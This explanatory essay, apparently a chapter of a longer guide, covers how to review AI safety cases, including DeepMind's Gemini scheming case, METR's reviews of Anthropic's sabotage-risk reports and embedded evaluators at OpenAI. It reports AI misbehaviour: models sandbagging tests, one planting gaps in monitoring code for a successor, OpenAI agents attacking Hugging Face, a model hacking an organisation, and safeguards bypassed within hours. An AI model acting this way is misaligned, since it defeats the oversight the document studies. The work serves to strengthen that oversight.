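If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind used published research and its own threat analysis to support the premise about what harm requires. It supported the premise about Gemini with tests on tasks that stood in for real scheming.

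An important advantage of this structure is that DeepMind did not have to prove that the model's aims were good. But the test results are evidence of safety only if severe harm requires both abilities, because otherwise a model that did poorly on the tests could still cause it.

### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, although some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise relied on published documents.

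The reviewers first studied how safety cases work. Each then read DeepMind's case and wrote down doubts alone, to avoid being influenced by the others. Between them, they had already noticed many of the problems they later worked out in detail. The more experienced reviewers found more problems.

Next they examined what the case covered. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text was mostly about harm through scheming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, with its 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the case to remain valid for successor models within four months. During those months,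 however, it would be working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, because developers want their models to plan well and understand their surroundings.

The team then modelled the whole system as 11 components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the access rules, the monitors and the people who assign and review the work. DeepMind's tests had covered only the language model. Instructions, stored notes and tool results could give a deployed agent knowledge of its surroundings that the language model lacked in the tests.

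The reviewers brainstormed routes to severe harm as a group and developed four of them. In one, a model that writes code for Google's monitoring tools leaves small gaps in them, and a more capable successor exploits the gaps months later. In another, which requires no bad intentions, staff hand over more and more work to AI until they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice a fault. The reviewers considered this second route highly plausible if oversight is weak.

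The reviewers then tested DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires stealth. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents were counterexamples, since neither involved stealth. DeepMind had also claimed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no worked examples in the paper, only a short comparison with how companies supervise employees.

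### Strong evidence for a narrow claim

To weigh DeepMind's test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The answer depends on the exact claim, as the hospital trial shows. An agent that never fails severely is certain to have a clean trial, while one that fails severely in 1 of every 10,000 tasks has a 5% chance, so a clean trial is 20 times as likely from the first agent. But an agent that fails severely once in a million tasks has a 97% chance of a clean trial. A clean trial is therefore good evidence against the higher failure rate but almost none against the lower one.

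Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's results qualitatively, because the tests overlapped and numerical probabilities would have been too subjective. They asked whether the tasks represented the abilities well, whether the model clearly did badly at them, and whether it would perform similarly in deployment. They found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and did not reliably show the aware behaviour those tests measured. But an approver needs to know whether the model lacks these abilities in deployment, and the results gave only "weak confirmation" of that.

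### The three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. The reviewers brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three they found most promising.

The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best on the tests, since a model might deliberately do badly to hide an ability. They said that the tests of situational awareness were narrow, and that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number. They also argued that observing a model's behaviour from outside cannot give enough confidence for such a high-stakes decision.

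According to the counter-case on human oversight, DeepMind had not described how its oversight worked. DeepMind's comparison with employees was also weak, because AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, they can produce more than people can read, and many copies can make the same mistake. Human supervisors may trust the systems too readily, grow tired of alerts or run out of time.

The remaining counter-case was that DeepMind had assessed its product but left out evidence about the processes and organisation behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, a successful test of the finished product is not enough without evidence of how the company designs, checks and manages it.

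DeepMind had identified some defeaters itself but did not estimate their size or explain why it could accept them. The reviewers concluded that the case had important gaps for a decision of this kind.

They also considered the tests thoughtful, commended DeepMind for publishing them, and found the case more open about its structure and possible defeaters than most public justifications for releasing a model. They attributed its shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

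DeepMind may never have intended the case to justify a deployment. Gemini 2.5 Pro's published description refers to it, but DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework, and the reviewers could not determine whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy the model. They judged it as if it had, which is a harsh standard for a research paper, and some of the missing documents may exist inside the company. I expect the objection to the premise about stealth to hold even if the reviewers get full access to DeepMind's internal documents, because it does not depend on the missing ones.

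### A procedure for other reviewers

Barrett and colleagues note that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before spending more time on it. A reviewer of the hospital case can therefore put the cheapest checks first:

1. Ask which decision the case supports and who will make it. If nobody knows, send it back.
2. Check that the top claim specifies the system, its use, the harm, the limit and an expiry date. If "loss of clinical systems" has no definition, send it back.
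3. Read the case alone and write down every doubt before hearing anyone else's.
4. Draw the whole system, including the staff and any programs that read the agent's output, and mark the parts that the tests covered.
5. Work out some routes to harm before reading the author's list, then compare the two.
6. At each step, suppose the sub-claims are true and look for a way the claim above them could still be false. This is how a reviewer would find the shared login server.
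7. For each piece of evidence, ask how likely it would be if the claim were false.
8. Write the best argument against approval and give the author a chance to answer it.
9. Return to the doubts from the first reading and check that none has disappeared.

The last check is easy to skip. When the DeepMind reviewers returned to their early notes, they found several significant points they had not developed. One was that the case covered whether the model could scheme, but not how inclined it was to do so.

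### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a catastrophe. In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that the same would hold for future models within a stated scope. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials. METR still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

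In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of the report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again without redactions. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this assessment of the risk because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. However, it considered several sub-claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in places.

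Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence against frequent harm but only weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. The evidence also depends on someone noticing the incidents. Anthropic disclosed only in September that one of its models had hacked an organisation in January. Because METR relied on experience after the release, its conclusion could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

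METR disagreed more with another Anthropic report, about the risks of AI that automates research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questions the report's survey evidence, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also argues that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

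METR judged both whether Anthropic's conclusion was right and how well the company had argued for it, so it could accept the conclusion even if some steps in the argument were weak. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed DeepMind's argument, mainly judged whether it supported the company's claim. An approver should ask a reviewer for both judgements, because a reviewer may think an agent is probably safe without thinking the document shows that it is.

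### Paperwork and confirmation bias

A safety case can be worse than useless if people trust it without checking it. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger of fuel igniting near a hot pipe. BAE Systems, which prepared the case, had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. People assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the case as paperwork. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not prevent this.

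Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who had tested multiversion software with John Knight, identified a more general problem in a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in regulation. People who argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

OpenAI's dissenting report and the DeepMind reviewers' counter-cases are attempts to do this. Barrett and colleagues credit Leveson with the idea. The reports and counter-cases can help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the objections. In the hospitals, the approver could refuse to sign until the author has answered each objection or the board has accepted it in writing. That would at least make open hazards visible, as the Nimrod's should have been.

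### Numbers for confidence

Some engineers calculate how much confidence to place in an entire safety case. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined proposed methods for this. They found little evidence that the results were trustworthy, since proponents usually offered only an example in which the answer looked plausible. They also showed that the methods could produce implausible answers.

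Multiplying the confidence in each step of a safety case can make a more careful case look worse. If a case has three independent steps, all of them necessary, and the author is 95% confident in each, the confidence in the conclusion is 86%. If a more careful author splits the same argument into six steps and assigns 95% to each, the result is 74%, even though the agent is the same.

The hospital group's 99% figure for its login limit is easier to defend because it concerns one simple rule rather than the whole argument. It is still a judgement, so the group should also show the result for 95%.

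### Departures from established practice

Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI uses the term without following the practice it refers to. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the argument for their safety. AI developers tend to write the safety case after building the model, and argue that the model is safe because they found nothing wrong. One published template places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument to connect them.

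The paper also warns against writing a separate safety case for each stage of development, since decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by starting during training, but they leave deployment to a different process. The hospital group can't influence how its supplier trained the model, but it can begin its safety case before connecting the agent to anything. Then, if the login server's location undermines the claim that "the damage stays within one hospital", the group can move the server instead of explaining the problem away.

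A more fundamental criticism is that established practice may not be enough for AI. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Decisions would then rest on unprincipled judgements under strong commercial pressure, and companies could carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". Long similarly argues that anyone who applies safety engineering to highly capable AI soon runs into unsolved scientific problems.

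This is a strong objection to claims about what a model can do, such as DeepMind's. It is weaker against the hospital case, which depends mostly on what the network lets the agent reach. But the hospital case also depends on the agent being unable to break through those limits, which becomes harder to support as models get better at hacking.

### Whether review catches errors

The evidence that review catches errors consists mostly of examples. The DeepMind reviewers found substantial problems using little more than published documents. METR reviewed earlier and revised versions of Anthropic's reports, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report on automated research. In the Nimrod case, review failed to catch errors. These examples don't show what share of errors a review normally finds, because nobody had a complete list of errors to compare with the reviewers'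 findings.

The hospital group can roughly estimate how many defeaters are still unfound by having two people review the case separately. Suppose one finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If she also found half of all the defeaters, there are 20 in total. Together the two reviewers found 16, so about four are still unfound.

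Like the estimates of unseen failures, this one is probably too low. Some defeaters are easier to notice than others, and two reviewers with similar training tend to notice the same ones. If neither has heard of the program that reads the agent's notes, their lists may overlap almost completely and both omit it.

The group could also test the reviewers by planting mistakes in a copy of the case, such as a test record for the wrong model version or a safeguard that depends on the agent's own log. If the reviewers find only two of five, the group should arrange a better review before relying on their approval.

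## Who reviews, with what access and what power

Planted mistakes can show whether reviewers are able to find problems in the hospital group's safety case. Whether they report what they find also depends on who pays them, who decides what they may see, and what happens to people who report unwelcome findings.

### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, divides independence into three kinds, which an approver can verify separately. Reviewers have technical independence if they did not help build the system and they work out for themselves what it is meant to do. They have managerial independence if an organisation separate from the developer decides what to examine, how and when, and can report the results without the developer's permission. They have financial independence if someone other than the developer controls the review's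 budget, so the developer can't end an awkward inquiry by cutting its funds.

The standard also describes "embedded" review, in which the developer's own employees check the work alongside their colleagues. This is the weakest form of review and compromises all three kinds of independence. AI companies instead use "embedded" for outside evaluators who work inside a developer, with access to its systems and staff. But these evaluators may still adopt the developers' assumptions after sharing an office with them for months.

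Suppose the hospital group's IT director, who chose the agent, asks a colleague to review it. The colleague took no part in the choice, so he may have technical independence. But the director sets his tasks and his budget, so he lacks managerial and financial independence. The board could provide both by choosing the reviewer itself, paying for the review from its own budget and receiving the report directly.

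An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that such arrangements matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show how much payment alone contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI agent.

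### Access and the right to publish

An independent reviewer also needs access, including the freedom to choose whom to interview. Suppose that 3 of the 20 people who work with the hospital agent know that the admissions program reads the agent's notes. A reviewer who interviews five of the 20 at random has a 60% chance of meeting at least one of them. With ten interviews, the chance is 89%. If the IT director picks the interviewees, the chance could be zero even if he has nothing to hide, because he would naturally pick the people who know most about the agent, not those who know about admissions.

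The right to publish matters because a supplier can otherwise choose which reviews the hospital group sees. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 1 in 5 chance of passing any one review. If the supplier commissions five reviews and their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will be favourable. The hospital group should therefore ask for every review the supplier commissioned, including any it stopped early.

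Reviewers may also have the power to stop a deployment. Two older arrangements, one in nuclear power and one in aviation, show how this power depends on independence, access and publicity.

### Public advice on nuclear reactors

In June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, warned the US Atomic Energy Commission about Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit. The committee did not think there was enough information to be sure that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Commission granted a construction permit two months later and at first kept the committee's letter confidential. In 1957 Congress made the committee permanent, told it to review applications for power reactors, and required the Commission to publish the committee's reports.

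The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms. Members report directly to the commissioners, not to the staff who prepare licensing decisions. Plant owners pay fees to the regulator, but they can't hire or dismiss committee members.

The committee can't refuse a licence, and the commissioners could still overrule it, as their predecessors did in 1956. But they would now have to do so in public, with the committee's reasons on record. That is probably a strong deterrent for a regulator that must answer to Congress and the courts. A private company that overruled its reviewers might face much less pressure.

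### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The FAA has the legal power to refuse an aircraft, but it has too few engineers to check every part of every design, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role when the company developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. An advantage of this arrangement is that the employees know the design and can see almost everything.

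The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aeroplane's nose down. Two of the aeroplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings from a single sensor on each triggered MCAS repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had listed and assessed mistaken activation of MCAS, but it assumed that pilots would respond within seconds and rated the failure as less than catastrophic.

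During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators found that Boeing had not updated some of the safety documents it gave the FAA. Information about MCAS was so fragmented that FAA staff struggled to recognise what it could do.

The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew important facts and did not pass them on. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who may act for it and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with those people.

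Boeing's employees had far better access than the nuclear committee has, but their employer controlled their pay and careers. The FAA could refuse to approve the aircraft, but that power was of little use while the agency lacked the information to use it. An approver should therefore ask how a reviewer's doubts would reach the person who can refuse approval.

### Conditions for embedded evaluators

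Outside teams have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, in what OpenAI describes as open-ended testing by the teams' own methods. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, as happened in July when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and outsiders can't check these procedures by sending the model requests.

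A pilot at OpenAI gave some support to this view. CNA reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the company's internal safeguards, and that OpenAI says it has fixed them, though the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

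- Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on the findings.
- Each company should use several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect certain critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
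- They should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, if their findings are unflattering.
- Their access should equal that of the senior employees who assess the same risks, except for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties. It should include private conversations with relevant staff.

Some signatories lead organisations, including Transluce, that do this work, so they have an interest in wider access and secure funding. But the letter's conditions would also stop evaluators from selling other services to the companies they review, and the nuclear and aviation cases give good reasons for most of the conditions. The conditions do not include a power to block a release.

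Apollo Research proposes a narrower design, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Working from claims makes it clear what a review has covered, but nobody may have written a claim about the failure that matters, as with the note about bed 4.

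### The agreements of late 2026

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Dashes mark terms that remain unclear.

| Reviewer | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Testing models, their alignment and their safeguards | – | Can speak directly to employees | Anthropic pays | – |
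| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their own alignment or controls | Four months | Employees whom OpenAI approves | – | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and a planned test of monitoring | – | – | None | After redaction |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | – | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | – | After redaction |
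| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | – | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | – | Some findings, after redaction |

None of the announced terms gives a reviewer a vote on whether to release a model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". That is right, because a developer should not be able to blame its reviewers for an accident, but Anthropic could keep that responsibility and still let someone else veto a release.

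Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the arrangement is not exclusive, so Accenture can work with other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

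Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. If that counts as significant business, the arrangement breaks the forum's first condition. In a well-known precedent from financial auditing, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after concealing huge debts, and Congress then banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, while a small evaluator might not be, but a harsh report could still hurt the managers in charge of the joint business.

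Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It is also discussing a pilot with METR, which would use its own funds. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Apollo Research says it keeps employees with a financial interest in a company out of any evaluation of that company. That rule covers individual conflicts of interest but not the conflict an organisation has when it needs companies to invite it back.

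Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has the least independent role of the four at OpenAI, since the main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The hospital should not count Goodfire's work as an independent review, though it may well help OpenAI build safer models.

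### How much Apollo can see and publish

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will study whether training rewards a model for undermining controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the model internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If all six work full-time, the project will take 24 person-months, about six times as much as the outside review of DeepMind's safety case.

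Apollo can see relevant code, data and training records, and can query intermediate versions of models, but only for the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would endanger security or would reveal intellectual property, but not simply because the information is unfavourable.

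OpenAI may also redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports. If an employee tells Apollo in conversation that, for example, the monitors missed a week of activity, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how that and any redactions limit its conclusions. This right is valuable because readers can give less weight to a conclusion whose evidence they can't see. METR had weaker terms for an earlier report on several companies, because the companies had to approve any non-public information it disclosed, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

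### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

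Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI approves the members of the research teams in many cases and gives each organisation different terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's review would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support the article's main points.

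OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that these assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. That is a reason to control devices and documents, but a weaker reason to require evaluators to tell management before they talk to a worried employee.

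By December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the pilot did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. The evaluations may still answer useful questions, but a hospital should not treat them as a review of OpenAI's models or safeguards as a whole.

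### The October dismissals

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to give them information. News emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was part of his job, and he believes he was really fired for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking OpenAI's intellectual property, which he denies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety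 researchers* (2026). In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company denies that safety concerns played any part in the decision and says it has never dismissed an employee for raising concerns. It also repeats its commitment to embedded assessors.

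Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because neither side has published the exchanges. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company had reason to act, since outside review can't continue if staff ignore the rules on confidential information. But other employees don't know what those three did wrong either, so some may avoid reviewers to be safe. A developer could reduce that fear by writing down what employees may share and having someone outside management hear any dispute. The hospital group needs the same protection for a technician who tells a reviewer that the weekly test of the update cap is often skipped.

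### What the rules require

European rules go furthest for general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to using qualified independent evaluators for their most advanced models, unless a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. The evaluators' findings do not bind the company. But under the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

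US rules vary by state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the legal news service Mondaq reported in April 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an outside auditor. Illinois SB 315 comes closer to compulsory review because it provides for outside audits of whether the largest developers follow their own frameworks.

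California lawmakers have considered two other approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers who obtained it would have gained some protection from lawsuits. They could therefore have been drawn to whichever certifier was easiest to satisfy. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and restricted their conflicts of interest, but would not have required developers to hire one. Bills can change a great deal before they become law, so a hospital's lawyers should check the final texts before relying on them.

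The White House accord of September 2026 commits the companies that signed it to independent external auditors, but it is voluntary. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November agreements, according to ITPro.

Carmakers would face a much stricter process under the planned UN regulation on automated driving. It would require them to present a safety case and have their safety management audited. In countries that apply the regulation, an approval authority could then refuse to let the vehicle on the road. An expert group agreed on a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum for a vote in June. A new regulation takes at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one could not apply before about the beginning of 2027.

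### Whether a reviewer can block a release

No outside evaluator in the American agreements has a comparable power over an AI model, although some of OpenAI's own leaders can stop a training run. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case from April, in which the UK's AISI tested the safeguards of an OpenAI model. Its experts found a general way past them in six hours. OpenAI said it had corrected the problem, and it released the model, but AISI had not been able to test the final version properly. OpenAI could have released it even if AISI had objected.

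A veto can also block safe agents. A reviewer may get the blame for an accident but little credit for a useful agent, which is a reason to refuse too often. Suppose each of four reviewers would wrongly refuse a safe agent one time in ten, independently of the others. If all four must approve it, at least one will refuse about 34% of the time. The hospitals would then lose any safety benefits the agent offers, such as faster security updates.

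The group could give one reviewer the power to delay the agent, and let the board overrule the reviewer only with a written explanation sent to all the senior clinicians. This is close to the nuclear committee's position, with the power to delay added. To enforce the delay, the network team would enable the agent's login only once it had the reviewer's signature or the board's explanation. The group can do this without a change in the law, and it can also refuse to buy from a supplier that won't show it the outside reviews of its model.

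### What reviewers can add

When the list of failures is incomplete, a reviewer may help most by thinking of failures that others would miss. The IT staff think first of servers and passwords, while an admissions clerk would think of the program that reads the agent's notes. Similarly, members of the nuclear advisory committee were among the first to warn that a molten core could break through its containment.

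Reviewers can also have different incentives. A project manager who has promised to start the agent on Monday has a reason to treat a strange log entry as harmless. A reviewer with no stake in the date can spend another week investigating it.

These advantages shrink if the same few organisations review every developer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI before on the kind of misbehaviour it is now assessing. That experience helps Apollo search for problems, but may also lead it to search where it has looked before.

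Reviewers cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, acknowledged afterward that he lacked good ways to understand what large groups of AI agents are doing and why, according to Mother Jones. Better access would have given him more transcripts, but he would still have lacked a method for understanding them.

Fermi 1 had an accident in October 1966, ten years after the committee's warning. A loose piece of metal blocked some of the reactor's coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The metal came from plates that the builders had added late as a safety measure, reportedly at the committee's urging. The committee was right that too little was known about the reactor, but it did not foresee this failure.

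A rough calculation shows how much a clean review should reassure the hospital group. Suppose the board thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent has a serious unlisted flaw, made up of 15 percentage points for flaws a good reviewer could recognise and 5 for flaws nobody yet knows how to recognise. If there is a recognisable flaw, the reviewer has a 60% chance of finding it. If she reports everything she finds, a report of no serious flaws lowers the chance of one from 20% to about 12%. If she keeps quiet about half of what she finds because she wants the supplier's next contract, the same report lowers it only to about 16%.

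More reviewers with different backgrounds could bring the figure down to about 6%, but no further, because nobody could recognise the remaining flaws. For those, the group has to rely on limiting what the agent can reach and on noticing early signs of harm. The board can't measure any of these percentages, and the 6% is the hardest to estimate.

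## Releasing in stages and withdrawing approval

A reviewer can't find a flaw that nobody knows how to recognise, so some flaws will first appear in real use. The hospital group can prepare for them by making its approval conditional. The agent would start with a small part of the job, take on more as evidence accumulates, and lose its permissions if the evidence turns out to be wrong. Many countries license new drivers in a similar way, letting them drive with an instructor, then alone with restrictions, then freely, with the possibility of losing the licence at any point.

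### Three stages for the hospital agent

The group knows least about the agent at the start, so clinicians must be able to tolerate the worst outcome of the first stage. A plan for the 12 months of the approval might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Worst outcome if the limits hold | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: four weeks | Handle all real requests, with a technician approving each command | A technician approves a harmful command | No attempt at anything severe, and no more new kinds of failure than the trial predicted |
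| 2: 12 weeks | Work alone on office computers, 500 tasks a day | 25 office computers stop working | The same, and every safeguard has passed its tests |
| 3: rest of the year | Work alone within its full operating limits | 25 computers stop working in one hospital, at most two in any ward | A new approval after 12 months |

At a minute per task, the first stage takes 33 hours of technicians' time a day, so the group can't continue it for long. But four weeks provide 56,000 real tasks, and an agent that attempts something severe in 1 of every 10,000 tasks would have less than a 1% chance of completing them all without such an attempt. The agent may be more careful while technicians are checking its commands, so the second stage lets it work alone where it can do little harm.

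The second stage lasts 12 weeks because some harms build up slowly. If the agent's old files fill a neighbouring disk after 60 nights, a four-week stage would end before that happened. Small stages also produce evidence slowly. At 500 tasks a day, the agent needs 16 weeks to do as much work as it did in the first four weeks.

Neither stage is long enough to test for the rarest disasters, since even a year without a multi-hospital loss would prove almost nothing. The group therefore needs warning signs that appear more often than the disasters do.

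### Indicators for each claim

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, first appeared in 2020. It calls for developers to define safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been harmed.

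One claim in the hospital case is that damage stays within one hospital. Its indicator could be the number of other hospitals where the agent's login works in the nightly test, with a threshold of zero. If the login worked at a second hospital, the group would have lost its main reason for approving the agent, even though no patient would be worse off that night and managers who counted only outages would not notice.

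Another claim is that the trial resembled real work. A good indicator of this is the rate of surprises, meaning tasks that show a kind of failure that never occurred in the trial.

### Why surprises matter more than failures

The total number of failures is a poor guide to what staff have missed. An agent that fails ten times a day in familiar ways may be safe, because a specific safeguard catches each failure. If an agent fails only once a day but in a new way each time, there may be no specific safeguard against any of its failures.

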